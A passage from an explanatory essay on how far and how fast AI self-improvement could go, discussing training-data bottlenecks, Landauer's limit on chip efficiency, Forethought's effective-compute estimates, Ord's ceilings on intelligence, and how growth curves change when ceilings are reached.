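Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI companies, sees a similar shortage now. To teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, his company needs experts in such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited. If each expert can produce a fixed amount of good data a year, the supply rises only as fast as the number of experts.

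Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. For example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. AI researchers could look for an equally efficient way to learn, develop it mostly in digital environments, and then need only a little real-world data in each new field. He also expects companies to spend as much as necessary.

The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI will discover how to do it within months. Speed also depends on how many real-world results an AI has to see one after another. Suppose learning to manage some kind of research takes 100 week-long projects, each building on the last. That would take nearly two years, however many copies of the AI there are. If the AI learned ten times as efficiently, it would take ten weeks. For a skill such as running a company for decades, even ten results would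 take far too long. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for skills with slow feedback and weaker for software research, where many experiments finish within days and AI already has plenty of practice.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Better chips can't reduce energy use indefinitely. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

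of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Before the erasure, the bit could be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The physical system has half as many possible states as before, and the laws of thermodynamics require the surroundings to become more disordered in return, which means that they absorb heat.

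Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares this with current chips. A calculation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. One joule could then power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. The best chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, this would take 44 years.

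A commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* sees much less room, estimating that chips are only three orders of magnitude from the limit and would take about 20 years to reach it. The estimate depends partly on how many erasures count as one calculation and how precise the calculation has to be.

Practical limits come earlier. In an ordinary circuit, the energy E that holds a bit in place turns into heat when the bit switches. Random thermal motion can flip the bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/k_BT). At Landauer's limit this probability is one half, so the bit is useless. Reducing it to one in 10¹⁵ takes about 50 times as much energy. Chips also use a lot of energy to move data along wires, and a circuit can approach Landauer's limit only by working very slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the current type of chip can become about 200 times as efficient, according to Forethought.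 If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years.

Cooling a chip lowers its Landauer limit, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the chip saved. A reversible computer, which never erases information, could in principle get below the limit, but no one has built one that could compete with ordinary chips. AI might help design one, but it can't change the limit.

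### Forethought's estimates

Forethought measures the total room for improvement in units of effective compute, which is the computing power needed to get the same result with today's software. A tenfold gain in software efficiency therefore counts the same as ten times as many chips.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | 40 |
| Chip technology, current type of chip | About 2 | 7 |
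| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | About 6 | 20 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, with all of the sun's energy | About 14 | 47 |

Software alone could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips could bring the total to 18, and more chips could bring it to 23 on Earth or 32 with all of the sun's energy. These estimates ignore regulation, cost and other human constraints.

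The software estimate assumes that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations while a person grows up and learns. Forethought guessed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each of these were as useful as one in the brain, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it matched the efficiency of human learning. Forethought then adds four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, learn from poor material, and have brains limited by the size of the skull. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

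The first step now looks too generous. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, 1/200 of what Forethought assumed for GPT-6. If a model trained with that much computation learned as much as a person does, the gap would be less than three orders of magnitude, and the total would be closer to 10 orders of magnitude than 12. The second step is mostly judgment, and Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note.

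For chip production, Forethought assumed that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. AI growth has already used some of this room. If the AI data centers of late 2025 ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 0.9% of the world's electricity, so their share could rise only about 33-fold before reaching 30%. This removes only half an order of magnitude from a total of about five.

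The practical effect of 12 orders of magnitude is hard to predict. At the recent rate of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase, they would add about 180 points, though nobody can test whether that rate would continue. For comparison, the best models of November 2026 were 24 points ahead of GPT-5.

### Ceilings on intelligence

Adding effective compute may also stop making AI more intelligent. Ord lists several ceilings at which growth could level off. The lowest would come from weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. The next could come from training data, which lacks much of what people know but can't put into words. Growth could then reach the limits of a particular technology. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program for the same chips, and the best silicon chip may be far less efficient than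 physics allows.

Resources set a higher limit than software and hardware. Even an AI with perfect software and hardware would start with only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion to the others would be slow. The highest limit is that of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game stacked against it, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system far into the future.

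Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it would continue to this highest ceiling. Ord thinks it could stall far below it. In his general equation

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

f is the push from self-improvement and g is a drag that starts small and grows with A. The drag could come from running out of possible improvements, but also from the difficulty of managing an ever more complex system. Growth stops where g catches up with f.

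The height of the plateau can depend heavily on the drag. If f is A^1.2 and g is 0.01 × A^1.5, growth stops when A reaches about 4.6 million. Doubling the drag lowers the plateau to about 460,000, a tenth as high. Two AI projects with slightly different designs could therefore level off at very different heights, even though the same laws of physics apply to both.

A new kind of software or chip could end the stall, but the stalled AI or the people working with it would have to invent it. Reed expects even very good automated researchers to be worse at finding new paradigms than at improving existing ones. If he is right, an explosion would most likely stop at the limits of neural networks or their training data, though those limits could still be far above human ability.

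### What a tenfold error about the ceiling changes

Under exponential growth, reaching a ceiling ten times as high takes only 3.3 more doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Forethought's range for software is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, so the highest ceiling is a million times the lowest, a difference of 20 doublings. If software efficiency doubled every two months, the highest ceiling would take a little over three years longer to reach than the lowest. At the recent pace of one doubling about every six months, it would take ten years longer.

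How soon growth reaches a limit depends on the shape of the curve. The table shows how long different curves take to grow from 1 to 1,000 and to 10,000, given the same initial growth rate and ignoring the slowdown near the ceiling.

| Growth | Time to 1,000 | Time to 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,441 years | 14,425 years | 12,984 years |
| Exponential, doubling every year | 10 years | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
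| Hyperbolic, p = 2 | 1.44 years | 1.44 years | 11 hours |

If feedback makes growth hyperbolic, even a very large error in estimating the ceiling hardly changes the predicted date of reaching it. But if a shortage of turbines or memory has made growth linear, a ceiling ten times as high takes about ten times as long to reach.
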